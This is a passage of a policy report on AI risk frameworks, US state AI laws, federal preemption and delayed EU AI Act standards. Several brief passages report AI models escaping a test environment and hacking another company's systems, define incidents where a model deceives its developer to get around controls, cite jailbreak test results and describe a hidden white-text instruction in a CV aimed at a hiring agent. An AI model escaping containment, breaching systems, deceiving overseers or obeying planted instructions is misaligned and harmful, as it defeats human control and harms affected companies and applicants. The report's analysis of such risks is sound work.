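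The framework's four functions are govern, map, measure and manage. NIST says "govern" applies to all of an organisation's work on AI risk, while an organisation can apply the other three to a particular system at a particular stage.

The seller of the hiring tool would start with "govern" by deciding who is responsible for the tool and who can stop its sale. Under "map", it would record where employers will use the tool and whom it could harm, including suitable applicants it wrongly rejects. Under "measure", it would choose and run tests and record the error rates of 4% and 9%. Under "manage", it would then decide what to do about the gap and how to watch for changes after the sale. The framework divides these functions into 72 more specific outcomes, one of which is that the organisation has evaluated fairness and bias and documented the results.

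None of the 72 sets a limit on the gap. The framework has to serve carmakers, hospitals and banks, and arc42's *NIST AI RMF* contrasts the framework's general process with the fixed controls of a prescriptive standard. NIST's slides, *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)*, define risk as a combination of how likely an event is and how serious its consequences would be. How much risk is acceptable depends on the use and the law, and NIST left that decision to organisations. A company could therefore document the 9%, judge it acceptable, sell the tool and still argue that it had followed the framework. That may be fine for a manager who wants a checklist, but a judge needs a way to decide whether the company complied.

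### Changes of direction in Washington

In an October 2023 executive order, President Biden directed NIST to write a generative AI companion to its AI Risk Management Framework and guidelines for testing advanced models. Within days, the administration announced an AI Safety Institute inside NIST. The companion, the Generative AI Profile, came out in July 2024 and suggested just over 200 actions to deal with 12 risks, including false output and help with building weapons.

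President Trump revoked the order on his first day in office in January 2025. The framework remained in place because it was based on an act of Congress and predated the order. In June 2025 the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Its new remit emphasized national security, foreign AI systems and voluntary agreements with American developers.

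CAISI continued to test models, and in September 2025 it published a comparison of three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. When the testers used a common jailbreak, a prompt designed to get around a model's safeguards, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American reference models. The result depends on the jailbreak used, and CAISI had instructions to look for weaknesses in foreign systems, but the choice of jailbreak alone is unlikely to explain such a large gap. In January 2026 CAISI published draft guidance on running automated benchmark tests of language models.

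This work is more useful to developers of large models than to an employer that uses a hiring tool, whose main federal reference is still the 2023 framework. The administration wants to change that framework too. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, it told NIST to remove the framework's references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion.

### Colorado's defence for companies that follow NIST or ISO

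Colorado's AI Act of May 2024 gave the NIST framework more legal weight than any other state law did. It covered AI systems that played a substantial part in important decisions about people, such as hiring and lending. The act required developers of these systems, and the companies that used them, to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination. Developers who met its requirements received a rebuttable presumption that they had taken such care, so the attorney general would have had to prove otherwise (Colorado General Assembly, 2024).

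A company that used a high-risk system also needed a risk management programme. According to Business Law Today's *Colorado Enacts Law Regulating High-Risk Artificial Intelligence Systems*, the programme had to be reasonable considering the guidance in "the latest version" of NIST's framework, the international standard ISO/IEC 42001 or another recognised framework. Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) explains that a programme consistent with NIST's framework could demonstrate reasonable care.

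The act also gave companies a separate defence, according to IRMI, a publisher on risk and insurance. It applied if a company found and cured a violation through user feedback, adversarial testing or an internal review, and otherwise complied with NIST's framework and ISO/IEC 42001 or with an equivalent. An employer that discovered unlawful discrimination in its hiring tool would therefore have had to fix the tool, not just show that it followed NIST's framework.

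The law did not settle what it meant to have "complied" with the NIST framework. Companies can seek certification under ISO/IEC 42001, but NIST does not certify anyone against its framework, so a court would have had to turn the framework's 72 general outcomes into a legal test, probably with the help of experts from each side. The state's attorney general could have narrowed the problem by issuing rules.

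Ohio set a precedent in cybersecurity in 2018, when it gave companies a defence against some lawsuits over data breaches if their security programmes reasonably conformed to a recognised framework, such as one of NIST's. When a framework is revised, Ohio gives companies a year to conform to the new version. Colorado's reference to the "latest version" had no such delay. If NIST had carried out the revision proposed in the AI Action Plan, the change would have applied immediately under a Colorado law against discrimination, without a vote in Colorado. The state would have lost control over part of its legal test, though the harm might have been limited, since a company could have followed ISO/IEC 42001 instead and the statute itself contained the duty to avoid discrimination.

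### Why the Colorado defence never took effect

Nobody ever used the defence, because the act was replaced before it took effect. It was due to apply from February 2026, but businesses complained that it was too complicated and that they were not ready. In August 2025 the legislature postponed it to 30 June 2026, according to BABL AI's *Colorado Governor Signs Landmark AI Consumer Protection Bill into Law* (2024), which the company later updated. Elon Musk's company xAI sued in April 2026. A federal court temporarily blocked enforcement on 27 April, according to Scace's *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law* (2026). Governor Jared Polis signed the replacement on 14 May.

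The lawsuit may have hurried the legislators, but they had already tried and failed to amend the act in two sessions in 2025, according to EPIC, an American privacy group. EPIC says the replacement removed the duty of care, the risk management programmes, the impact assessments and the reports to the attorney general. The replacement also removed the defence for following NIST or ISO, according to GLACIS (2026), a compliance vendor.

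Colorado's *Senate Bill 26-189* relies on disclosure instead. An employer that uses the hiring tool and rejects an applicant must explain in plain language within 30 days what part the tool played. The applicant can ask to correct wrong personal data and request a review by a trained person with authority to overturn the decision, though only "to the extent commercially reasonable". These rights could help someone whom the tool wrongly rejected, but they would not reveal the gap between the two groups, because each applicant sees only one decision.

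The new act takes effect on 1 January 2027, and the attorney general must adopt rules on explanations and human review by then. His office held a hearing on its draft rules on 26 October, less than ten weeks before the deadline. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) objected on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, that companies needed at least twelve months after the final rules. The attorney general had offered only to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" at first, which Crenshaw noted was not a binding promise. Colorado thus stopped relying on an outside framework, but the details of its law will still be settled only shortly before it takes effect. Mills (2026) reported in *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* that xAI's litigation was also continuing in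 October, and Davis Wright Tremaine warned in *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) that the litigation could delay the new act.

### Texas

Texas passed a narrower law, the Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, in June 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. It bans a short list of practices, such as developing an AI system with the intent to discriminate unlawfully or to incite people to harm themselves. The gap between 4% and 9% would not be enough to break this law, because a difference in outcomes does not by itself prove intent.

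Texas also offers a defence to companies that discover their own violations. One way to qualify is through an internal review, if the company "substantially complies with the most recent version" of NIST's Generative AI Profile or another recognised framework. Legislators named the Profile rather than NIST's main framework, although the law covers all kinds of AI. A company whose hiring tool generates no text would find much of the Profile irrelevant and would do better to rely on the main framework as "another" recognised one.

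NIST wrote the Profile because of Biden's executive order, and Texas gave it legal effect five months after Trump revoked that order. The federal government has no obligation to keep the Profile up to date for Texas.

The Texas attorney general must give a company 60 days to fix a violation before suing. Because companies can avoid a case this way, few may ever need the defence, and courts may rarely decide what substantial compliance means.

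### California's duty to explain

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, applies to developers of the most powerful models. Large developers must publish a framework describing how they test for catastrophic risk, what safeguards they use, and how they approach "incorporating national standards, international standards, and industry-consensus best practices". The law does not name a specific standards document, and it gives no legal protection to companies that follow one.

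This wording avoids some of the problems with Colorado's law. If NIST revised its framework badly, a developer could explain why it preferred an older edition or an ISO standard. CAISI's draft guidance on benchmark tests could also become relevant as soon as it was final, without California having to amend the law. But a developer can comply with a thin explanation, because the law does not say how much of any standard a developer must adopt.

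However, SB 53 requires the developer to follow the framework it publishes, which turns a voluntary company policy into a legal duty with penalties of up to $1 million for each violation. This gives companies an incentive to promise less, because committing to a demanding standard increases their legal risk.

### New York's RAISE Act before and after its rewrite

New York at first put more of the substance into the statute. The bill its legislature passed in June 2025 would have prohibited developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill, the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, on 19 December, but lawmakers had reportedly agreed to amend it at her request when they returned in January, according to the law firm A&O Shearman.

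The replacement text, New York State Legislature's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), drops the prohibition and largely follows California's law. It repeats California's wording on national and international standards almost exactly, but requires a developer to describe "in detail" how it "handles" them. The maximum fine is now $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Only companies with annual revenue above $500 million count as large developers, so a first fine would be less than 0.2% of a developer's annual revenue.

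New York still wrote several duties into the law itself. Developers must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours, while California allows 15 days. Large developers must register with a new office in the state's financial regulator and pay the office's running costs. Every three months, they must normally send it a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risks from models they use internally. The law's binding text also lets them publish the required information about a new model in a system card or model card, whereas the AI Act mentions model cards only in a recital.

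Precise duties can also be too narrow. Most kinds of critical safety incident in the act involve death, injury or harm from a catastrophic risk. The act sets the threshold for a catastrophic risk at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face in July 2026 with no reported harm on that scale. Under New York's definition, such an incident would probably count only if a model had deceived its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, and in a way that showed a materially higher catastrophic risk.

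Of these laws, New York's rewritten act links to federal guidance most carefully. The state office may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document on incident reporting if it is at least about as strict as New York's own rule. A developer can then choose to follow the federal document, but if it makes that choice and fails to comply, it breaks New York law. If the document later becomes too weak, the office must withdraw the designation. Voluntary guidance can therefore become binding, but a new federal administration cannot lower the state's requirements by weakening that guidance, as it might have done under Colorado's first act.

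| Law | How it uses standards | Position on 6 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Colorado AI Act, 2024 | NIST and ISO/IEC 42001 could support a presumption of reasonable care and a defence | Replaced before it took effect |
| Colorado SB 26-189, 2026 | Sets disclosure and review duties; the attorney general writes the detail | Due to apply from 1 January 2027, subject to litigation |
| Texas Responsible AI Governance Act, 2025 | Following a NIST profile or similar framework can support a defence | In force since January 2026 |
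| California SB 53, 2025 | Developers explain how they incorporate standards | In force since January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act, 2025, rewritten 2026 | As in California, with more duties in the statute | Registration open; applies from 1 January 2027 |

### Federal attempts to override the states

Illinois has also passed a frontier AI law, SB 315, which takes effect in 2027, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026). A company that sells across the country may have to follow several of these laws at once, so developers have asked for one national rule. The current proposals in Congress would stop states from enforcing some of their AI laws, whereas states adopted the common boiler code by choice.

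In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill. On 11 December President Trump signed an executive order that set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court. GLACIS points out that an order can pressure states but that only Congress or a court can displace their laws.

Later bills combined limits on state AI laws with federal duties for developers. In June 2026 two members of the House, the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, published a draft that would require large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks. It would also bar states for three years from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models", according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. That phrase fits SB 53 and the RAISE Act better than Colorado's new law,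 which mainly concerns how companies use AI to make decisions. A safety group criticized the draft for doing too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

A Senate draft in September went further in both regulating AI companies and limiting state laws. It would give the companies a duty of care and let the federal government block unsafe models, but it would also override state laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). Congress had passed neither draft by early December.

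The uncertainty matters even if no override ever passes, because companies have less reason to invest in complying with a state law that may disappear, and states have less reason to hire staff to enforce it. New York has gone ahead anyway. Its registration portal opened on 10 November, and a week later Attorney General Letitia James announced a unit to enforce the RAISE Act, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026).

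### Flexibility and the evidence from enforcement

In *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), an American Enterprise Institute report, John Bailey defends the approach of California, New York and Illinois. He argues that when a technology changes faster than detailed rules can, regulation should start with mandatory transparency. The history of the compute thresholds supports him, since none of them changed even as models did, and a duty to publish a framework doesn't go out of date in the same way.

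Flexible duties are hard to enforce, as an early dispute under SB 53 showed. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking the law when it released a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI had rated the model as high-risk for cybersecurity, and the group argued that the company's own framework then required safeguards to prevent the model from acting against its developer's wishes. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous and that it had meant to require those safeguards only for models that could also work autonomously for long periods. OpenAI had written the disputed text and could clarify it in its own favour. Without SB 53, however, the group could have accused the company only of breaking a promise, not of breaking the law.

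There is much less evidence about whether the laws make companies safer. New York's legislators found that the major developers had already adopted safety frameworks voluntarily but that not all of them disclosed enough. The legislators cited no survey or count, so their finding explains why they acted but cannot be used as a baseline for measuring the law's effect. Counting the companies that say they use NIST's framework would not settle the question either, because a company can adopt the framework's terms without changing its decisions. A better study would compare what similar companies test, fix or withhold before and after a duty applies, including some companies just below the revenue threshold.

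From 2027, California is due to publish anonymised summaries of the incidents reported to it, and New York is due to do the same from 2028. A low number of reports could mean that the models are safe, that companies are not reporting incidents, or that the definition of an incident is too narrow. Outsiders may not be able to tell which from the anonymised summaries.

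## European standards that missed the law's deadlines, 2023 to 2026

The EU set dates for the AI Act's high-risk duties before the standards were finished, whereas American states gave legal effect to documents that already existed. The EU counted on a committee, JTC 21, to finish the standards in time, but the committee missed its deadlines. In July 2026, days before the duties for hiring tools and similar systems would have begun, the EU postponed them by 16 months.

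### A request sent before the law was final

The Commission sent CEN and CENELEC its first request for AI standards on 22 May 2023, before the Parliament and the Council had started to negotiate the final text of the Act. Starting early made sense because a European standard usually takes three to five years, and most duties for high-risk systems would begin only two years after the Act entered into force. But their committee had to work from a proposal that could still change, and its deadline of April 2025 gave it 23 months.

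In September 2024, a month after the Act entered into force, CEN and CENELEC told the Commission about "significant delays". European Parliament Research notes that they missed the April 2025 deadline, and the Commission replaced the request. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.6.2025 on a standardisation request* (2025) listed the same ten subjects and set a new deadline of 31 August 2025, ten weeks away. It also asked for progress reports every three months, which made the first report due after the deadline. The standards bodies missed this deadline too, and the Commission can hardly have expected them to meet it, since it had described the subjects as "technically complex and novel".

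### The faults in the drafts

European Commission officials reviewed all the draft standards in February 2025. The Commission told the Ombudsman that the main problems were the level of technical detail, how the standards fitted together, and their structure and scope.

The Commission wanted the standards to contain "objectively verifiable criteria" wherever possible, so detail mattered. If a rule said only that a hiring tool's error rates must not differ "unduly", two laboratories could disagree about whether rates of 4% and 9% complied. Specifying the measure and the sample size would make the rule objectively verifiable.

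Consistency between the standards mattered because the same gap could fall under bias, data quality, accuracy or risk management. If each standard used a different measure, the seller could pass one and fail another. The committee plans a guide to how the standards relate, CEN-CENELEC's *Overview and architecture of standards in support of the EU AI Act*. The guide will contain no requirements and give no presumption of conformity, so it can help a company navigate the standards but can't resolve a conflict between them.

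The review gave more work to a committee that was already behind schedule, two months before its deadline, but it probably saved time overall. When the Commission relied on outside consultants for such checks, faults often surfaced only after a committee had finished, which led to rejections or further revisions.

### Why the Commission turned down ISO/IEC 42001

The European Commission compared ISO/IEC 42001, the standard on AI management systems that ISO and IEC published in December 2023, with Article 17, the Act's rule on quality management. It found "foundational differences" in their concepts of risk and their aims. The standard had seemed to offer a way to save time, because European committees prefer to build on international standards where they can, according to the Commission's *General FAQ*. The 2025 request allowed this if the definitions, objectives and requirements matched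 the Act's.

ISO's idea of risk centres on the organisation's own objectives, while the Act's centres on harm to people. For example, the seller of the hiring tool might be able to close the gap between 4% and 9% for €200,000, but expect the gap to cost it only €50,000 in complaints and lost sales. As a business risk, the gap would not be worth fixing. Under the Act, the harm to wrongly rejected applicants would still count, even if none of them complained.

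ISO/IEC 42001 does also tell an organisation to assess how its AI systems could affect individuals and society. But the organisation sets its own objectives and decides which controls it needs, whereas a provider under the AI Act can't choose which of the Act's requirements to meet.

EN 18286, the European replacement for ISO/IEC 42001, appeared two and a half years after it. The Commission could have filled the gap sooner by citing the international standard, but authorities would then have had to presume that a company had met Article 17 even though its procedures might mainly protect the company. Colorado accepted that risk in its first AI act, which let companies rely partly on ISO/IEC 42001 in a defence against claims of discrimination.

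Companies already certified to ISO/IEC 42001 or ISO 9001, the general quality management standard, do not have to start from scratch, because the public enquiry draft of EN 18286 has an annex for each that matches its clauses to that standard.

### The October 2025 shortcut

In mid-October 2025, six weeks after the second missed deadline, the technical boards of CEN and CENELEC adopted what they called exceptional measures. According to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards*, a small group of experts already active in JTC 21 would finish six of the most delayed drafts. The working groups that had been writing them would then receive the drafts "for information and final comments". The boards aimed to have the standards available by the last quarter of 2026.

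The boards also allowed CEN and CENELEC to skip the formal vote and publish after a positive result at the public enquiry. The committee would deal with any comments in the next edition, which it would begin preparing immediately.

Some of the committee's experts protested that, after negotiating a text for years, they would now only get to comment on someone else's version. CEN-CENELEC answered that the measures were temporary, that it had consulted the publicly funded stakeholder groups, and that the enquiry would remain open to everyone. But an open enquiry doesn't guarantee that errors are fixed before publication. If a campaign group finds a serious error and the national bodies approve the draft anyway, the error goes into the first edition, and the Commission must then decide whether to cite a standard that its authors already plan to correct.

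The measures have produced little so far. EN 18286, the only standard to reach the Official Journal, does not seem to have been one of the six, since CEN-CENELEC was already about to open the enquiry on it when it announced the measures. EN 18286 also didn't use the shortcut, because the national bodies still held a formal vote. On 21 October 2026, three weeks into the target quarter, European Parliament Research still described all the other standards as under development.

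### How much each cause explains

The first deadline was probably too short from the start. EN 18286 took 41 months, which is within the normal range for a European standard, yet its citation came 18 months after that deadline. By this measure, the Commission had asked the committee to work faster than usual.

The late legal text explains only part of the delay. JTC 21 had to adjust its drafts when the Act changed, but the Commission wrote in 2025 that the scope and technical content of the standards should stay the same as in 2023. The final Act had also been public for 13 months when the committee missed its second deadline.

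Immature methods were a more serious obstacle. The request requires the committee to set verifiable criteria and reflect the state of the art, defined as technical capability based on "consolidated findings of science, technology and experience". Researchers have few such findings on the robustness of large neural networks, so the committee often could not be both precise and well founded. The order in which the standards have appeared fits this explanation, because a company can organise its quality management without an agreed measure of bias or robustness. But immature methods do not easily explain why the standard on logging, which covers the records a system keeps of its own operation, was also still a draft in July 2026, since logging needs little new science.

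The scale of the work better explains why the logging standard was late. JTC 21 had published 18 documents by July 2026 and had 35 in development, according to Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg's standards authorities. The same experts often work on several of them. Most of the standards for the Act also have to suit every sector, so an expert on medical scanners and an expert on recruitment must agree on one text.

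JTC 21 has more than 140 experts, but far fewer may have had the time and skill to draft. To speed up the work, the boards picked a small group from people already working on it and removed a vote. This suggests they blamed the delays on the search for consensus as well as the difficulty of the subject. The committee's working documents are confidential, so outsiders cannot easily be more exact.

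### Common specifications

Article 41 of the Act also lets the Commission fill the gap with common specifications, its own technical requirements, if the standards bodies miss the deadline in a request and no suitable standard is likely to be cited within a reasonable period. A company that follows common specifications gets the same presumption of conformity as with a harmonised standard. A company that departs from them must show that its own solution is at least as good, so in practice they are more binding than standards.

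By September 2025 the standards bodies had missed the deadline. It was debatable whether a citation was likely within a reasonable period. The Commission told the Ombudsman that it had no plans at that stage to write common specifications but would reconsider if the finished standards proved inadequate. In the meantime it might publish guidance, which carries no presumption of conformity.

The Commission said it planned no common specifications because standards reflect a consensus among industry and society. Officials writing them would also have faced the same lack of settled test methods as JTC 21, with about a dozen reviewers instead of 140 experts. They could still have covered the easier subjects, such as logging, and left robustness to the committee. Announcing in advance that none were planned also made common specifications much less useful as a threat.

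### From a conditional date to a fixed one

The Commission would not write the rules itself and the committee could not finish them, so the remaining option was to postpone the deadlines. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and Mistral AI, asked for a two-year pause, but a Commission spokesman said there would be none. On 19 November the Commission proposed a postponement in a package called the Digital Omnibus.

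The proposal tied the start of the high-risk duties to a Commission decision that enough support for compliance was available, in the form of standards, common specifications or guidance. The duties would begin six months after that decision for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as hiring, and twelve months after it for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices. If no decision came, they would begin on 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, respectively.

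The Parliament and the Council dropped the condition and kept the two final dates. The Parliament's position dates from 16 June 2026 and the Council's decision from 29 June (Council of the EU, 2026). *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (European Parliament and Council, 2026) was signed on 8 July, appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July and entered into force on 27 July, six days before the rules for hiring tools were originally due to apply.

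| | Original date | Commission's proposal | Date adopted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Listed uses, such as hiring | 2 August 2026 | 6 months after the Commission confirms that support is available, at the latest 2 December 2027 | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 12 months after that confirmation, at the latest 2 August 2028 | 2 August 2028 |

The adopted dates can never be earlier than those the proposal would have produced. If the Commission had confirmed on 1 December 2026 that support was available, hiring tools would have had to comply from June 2027. Now they have until December 2027, even if every standard is ready before then. In exchange, companies know the date in advance, whereas under the proposal a seller might have had only six months' notice of when its duties would begin.

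A fixed date also weakens an incentive to delay. Many of the experts who write the standards work for companies that will have to follow them, and under the proposal a slower committee could have postponed those companies' duties, up to the final date. With fixed dates, delay doesn't benefit the companies unless the EU postpones again, and the EU will find it harder to convince people that it won't because it has already done so once.

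The regulation lists late standards as one reason for the delay, along with late common specifications, late guidance and member states that had not set up their authorities on time. The original date might therefore have been postponed even if the standards had been ready.

### The case for and against postponement

The case for postponement was strongest for AI in regulated products. Some European product laws let a manufacturer assess its own product if it has followed harmonised standards. Under the amended Article 43, a manufacturer whose product contains high-risk AI can do this only if it has applied harmonised standards or common specifications that cover all of the Act's technical requirements for such systems. Until those exist, it has to pay an outside body to assess the product. The EU was also late in setting up the system of outside assessment.

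The seller of a hiring tool can assess its own compliance with or without a standard, so missing standards don't keep it off the market, but they do leave it less certain that it complies. Two companies could read "appropriate level of accuracy" differently, and so could the authorities of two member states. The regulation cites the risk of uneven application as one reason standards and guidance need to arrive in time. Yet hiring tools got the longer postponement, 16 months rather than 12.

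Kilian, Jäck and Ebel (2025), in *Making digital regulation work*, studied the role of standards from the perspective of AI providers, including start-ups, and based their policy recommendations on the difficulties they found. Kilian sits on the board of the German AI Association and runs a company that tests AI systems, and Jäck works for an institute linked to the investment firm General Catalyst. Some of these interests conflict, since a testing company gains when legal duties apply and start-ups gain from a delay. Their evidence concerns what compliance requires of companies, but research on providers cannot measure how a delay harms the people whom the providers' systems assess.

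If employers use the hiring tool on 100,000 suitable applicants from group B during the 16-month delay, it wrongly rejects 9,000 of them, 5,000 more than it would at group A's error rate. Without the delay, the Act would have required sellers to examine their data for bias before putting a new tool on sale, though this would not necessarily have prevented all 5,000 extra rejections. Equality law still applies in the meantime. In January 2026 the EU's data protection authorities asked legislators to keep the delay as short as possible.

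Opponents can also point out that the duties never depended on the standards, since a company may prove compliance in other ways. Companies that prepared for August 2026 spent money that slower competitors have so far saved.

The delay will also have effects after the duties begin in December 2027. A company that has sold at least one unit of a system before then may keep selling the same type and model without meeting the duties, as long as the design does not change significantly. Systems meant for public authorities have a final deadline for compliance, but a hiring tool for private employers does not, so its seller could release it in November 2027 and sell it for years without meeting the duties. Retraining the tool to comply might count as a significant change and bring the full duties into force, so the exemption can discourage the improvements that the Act is meant to encourage. Frequent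 updates will limit how long many software companies can use the exemption.

The legislators could have postponed only the duties that needed a standard. A company has good reason to wait for JTC 21's standards before choosing how to measure robustness, but it can keep logs, write instructions for employers and name someone responsible for the tool without them. Postponing all the duties together was easier to explain and negotiate, but it gave companies extra time for tasks they already knew how to do.

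### What EN 18286 requires

CEN and CENELEC adopted EN 18286 on 12 July 2026, four days after the Omnibus was signed, and the Commission cited it that October in Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2274, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*.

In this standard, quality means complying with all of the Act's requirements for providers, whereas in many other quality standards it means satisfying customers. The enquiry draft, part of which iTeh published, covers a product from the first idea to its retirement. The seller of the hiring tool would have to identify the laws that apply to it, write a strategy for complying with them, and give named people responsibility and authority. It would need procedures for managing data, checking the tool before release, and dealing with suppliers and later changes. After the sale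 it would have to monitor the tool, correct failures and report serious incidents. The work can vary with the size of the company as long as the level of protection stays the same.

The draft also has an annex on consulting people whose fundamental rights the system could affect, such as job applicants in the case of a hiring tool. The annex is guidance, so a company can claim to follow the standard without using the annex's procedure.

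Two features may have helped EN 18286 to finish first. The draft had no "normative references", meaning other documents that a user must follow to comply, so it could go ahead while the rest of the set was unfinished. It did point readers to the draft on risk management for more about fundamental rights. EN 18286 also deals with a company's organisation, which committees had been standardising for decades. It has clauses on competence and on resources, although under the Commission's checklist standards should set requirements for products and not for these aspects of a company. The Commission sensibly cited it anyway, since Article 17 regulates the provider and not the product.

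EN 18286 changes a good deal for Article 17, though CEN-CENELEC's announcement went further and said "this standard changes everything". The seller must now have a procedure for testing its tool, but the standard does not require it to compare error rates, and sets neither the number of applicants to include nor a limit on the gap in error rates. Those details depend on standards that are still drafts, or on the seller.

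| Subject of the request | Main drafts listed in July 2026 | What the seller of the hiring tool needs to know |
|---|---|---|
| Risk management | prEN 18228 | Which harms to applicants it must consider |
| Data quality | prEN 18284, with prEN 18283 on bias | Whether its data represent group B well enough, and how to measure the gap |
| Logging | prEN 18229-1 | What the tool must record about each rejection |
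| Transparency | prEN 18229-2 | What it must tell employers about error rates |
| Human oversight | prEN 18229-3 | How a recruiter can notice and overrule a mistake |
| Accuracy | prEN 18281 for computer vision; ISO/IEC 23282 for language | How to measure wrongful rejections |
| Robustness | None with robustness in its title | How the tool should cope with unusual applications |
| Cybersecurity | prEN 18282 | Which attacks the tool must withstand |
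| Conformity assessment | prEN 18285 | How to check and document all of this |

The Luxembourg data sheet lists only major projects, so work on robustness may be going on under another title. But robustness was one of the first three subjects SC 42 took up in 2018, and eight years later companies still have no cited standard for it.

The new dates leave little time. EN 18286 took 349 days from the start of its public enquiry to its citation. At that pace, a draft must enter enquiry by 18 December 2026 for the Commission to cite it by 2 December 2027, and companies would have no time to apply it before their duties began. To give them six months, the enquiry would need to have opened by June 2026. The cybersecurity standard might meet this schedule, since the Slovenian edition of CEN's *prEN 18282* (2026) is dated 1 July 2026. The formal-vote shortcut could save the others some months.

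The 2025 request expires on 28 February 2027, so the Commission will probably have to extend or replace it. The Omnibus also requires the Commission to make another request, "without undue delay", for standards that would let manufacturers comply with the AI Act and product laws together. Those standards are supposed to build on harmonised standards the Commission has already cited for the Act, but so far it has cited only one.

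### AI agents changed while the committee was writing

An AI agent pursues a goal through a series of actions, such as searching the web, running programs or sending messages, and decides on each step itself. When the Commission made its first request in May 2023, agents were mostly experiments. Auto-GPT, released that spring, could call a language model repeatedly to work on a task, but it often repeated the same steps without making progress. In October 2024, a month after the standards bodies reported their delays, Anthropic released a model that could operate a computer by moving the cursor and typing. OpenAI released Operator, which used a web browser for a person, in January 2025, shortly before the Commission reviewed the drafts. By July 2026, OpenAI's models could escape a test environment and break into another company's systems.

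The list of standards reflects an earlier understanding of AI. One European draft covers the accuracy of computer vision, and an international one covers classification, regression, clustering and recommendation. SC 42 has since added projects on generative AI, including guidance on its risks and output quality. None of the major European or international projects that Portail Qualité lists refers to agents in its title.

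Agents still fall under the standards, which the Commission expects to be technology-neutral. A duty to keep logs applies to agents and classifiers alike, but test methods designed for classifiers may not work for agents. The original hiring tool reads an application and accepts or rejects it, so researchers can run it on 2,000 applicants and count the errors. An agent might also search for information about each applicant, write to former employers and arrange interviews. If it takes 20 steps and gets each one right 99% of the time, it completes all 20 correctly only 0.99^20, or about 82%, of the time. This assumes that errors are independent and that the agent never corrects itself, and neither is quite true. A standard would have to specify whether to count wrong steps or wrong outcomes, and what to do when the agent takes a different route each time.

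Human oversight also becomes harder, because a recruiter can review a list of 50 rejections but not the several thousand actions behind them. An applicant could also hide an instruction to recommend an interview in a CV, using white text on a white background that the agent would read. Article 15's rule on adversarial examples probably covers this, but the cybersecurity standard will have to define a test for it.

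EN 18286 should work better, because procedures for managing suppliers, changes and monitoring are useful whatever the system can do. But agents make it harder to tell who has to follow the standard. The Act classifies systems by their intended purpose, and a company may sell a general office agent without mentioning recruitment. If an employer then uses the agent to screen applicants, the employer can legally become the provider of a high-risk system. Under the Omnibus, the original seller must normally help a new provider with documents, technical access and information about known failures. This duty does not apply if the seller has clearly specified that customers must not turn its product into a high-risk system. Such a clause in the terms of sale could therefore leave the employer responsible for running the quality management system in EN 18286 for a product it did not build and has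 no right to inspect.

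## Who writes standards that have legal effect, 2016 to 2026

EN 18286 now carries a presumption of conformity, although no parliament voted on its text. Experts wrote it in closed meetings, and two private organisations, CEN and CENELEC, published it.

This matters more for a standard on bias than for one that fixes the thread of a screw. Suppose a later standard lets the hiring tool's error rates differ by a ratio of up to 1.25. A rejected applicant from group B cannot vote out the people who chose that number, or find out who proposed it or who employed the proposer. In *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, a letter of September 2025, the European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, wrote that CEN and CENELEC would have to make "broader discretionary choices" about safety and fundamental rights as well as technical choices. She added that following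 a harmonised standard can in practice be a company's only way to show that it complies.

Legal scholars had made a similar complaint about the draft Act in 2021. In *For a standardisation governance act* (2024), the European consumer organisation BEUC proposed that EU law should never use standards to define ethical values or fundamental rights, and that laws should leave standards bodies little room for interpretation. This proposal would help with future laws, but the AI Act already requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy, and somebody has to decide what is appropriate for a hiring tool.

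### Two rulings of the Court of Justice

On 27 October 2016 the EU's Court of Justice ruled in James Elliott Construction that harmonised standards form part of EU law even though private bodies write them. The judges stressed that the Commission controls the process, since it must subject the standards bodies' work to "detailed monitoring" and confirm that a final draft complies with the law before publishing a reference to it.

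According to its reply to the Ombudsman, the European Commission responded by revising its template for standardisation requests and writing guidance for the officials who check finished standards. It also began to publish references to standards in the Official Journal's legislation series instead of its communications series. The ruling made it harder for the Commission to disclaim responsibility for the content of standards, though it did not change who writes them.

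The second ruling, of 5 March 2024, concerned who may read harmonised standards. Two organisations, Public.Resource.Org and Right to Know, had requested some from the Commission and sued it for access. Under EU law, an institution must refuse to release a document if releasing it would harm someone's commercial interests, unless there is an overriding public interest in disclosure. Standards bodies have a commercial interest because they sell their standards. The Court held that the public interest in free access to the law outweighed that commercial interest, so the Commission must now disclose any standard that forms part of EU law.

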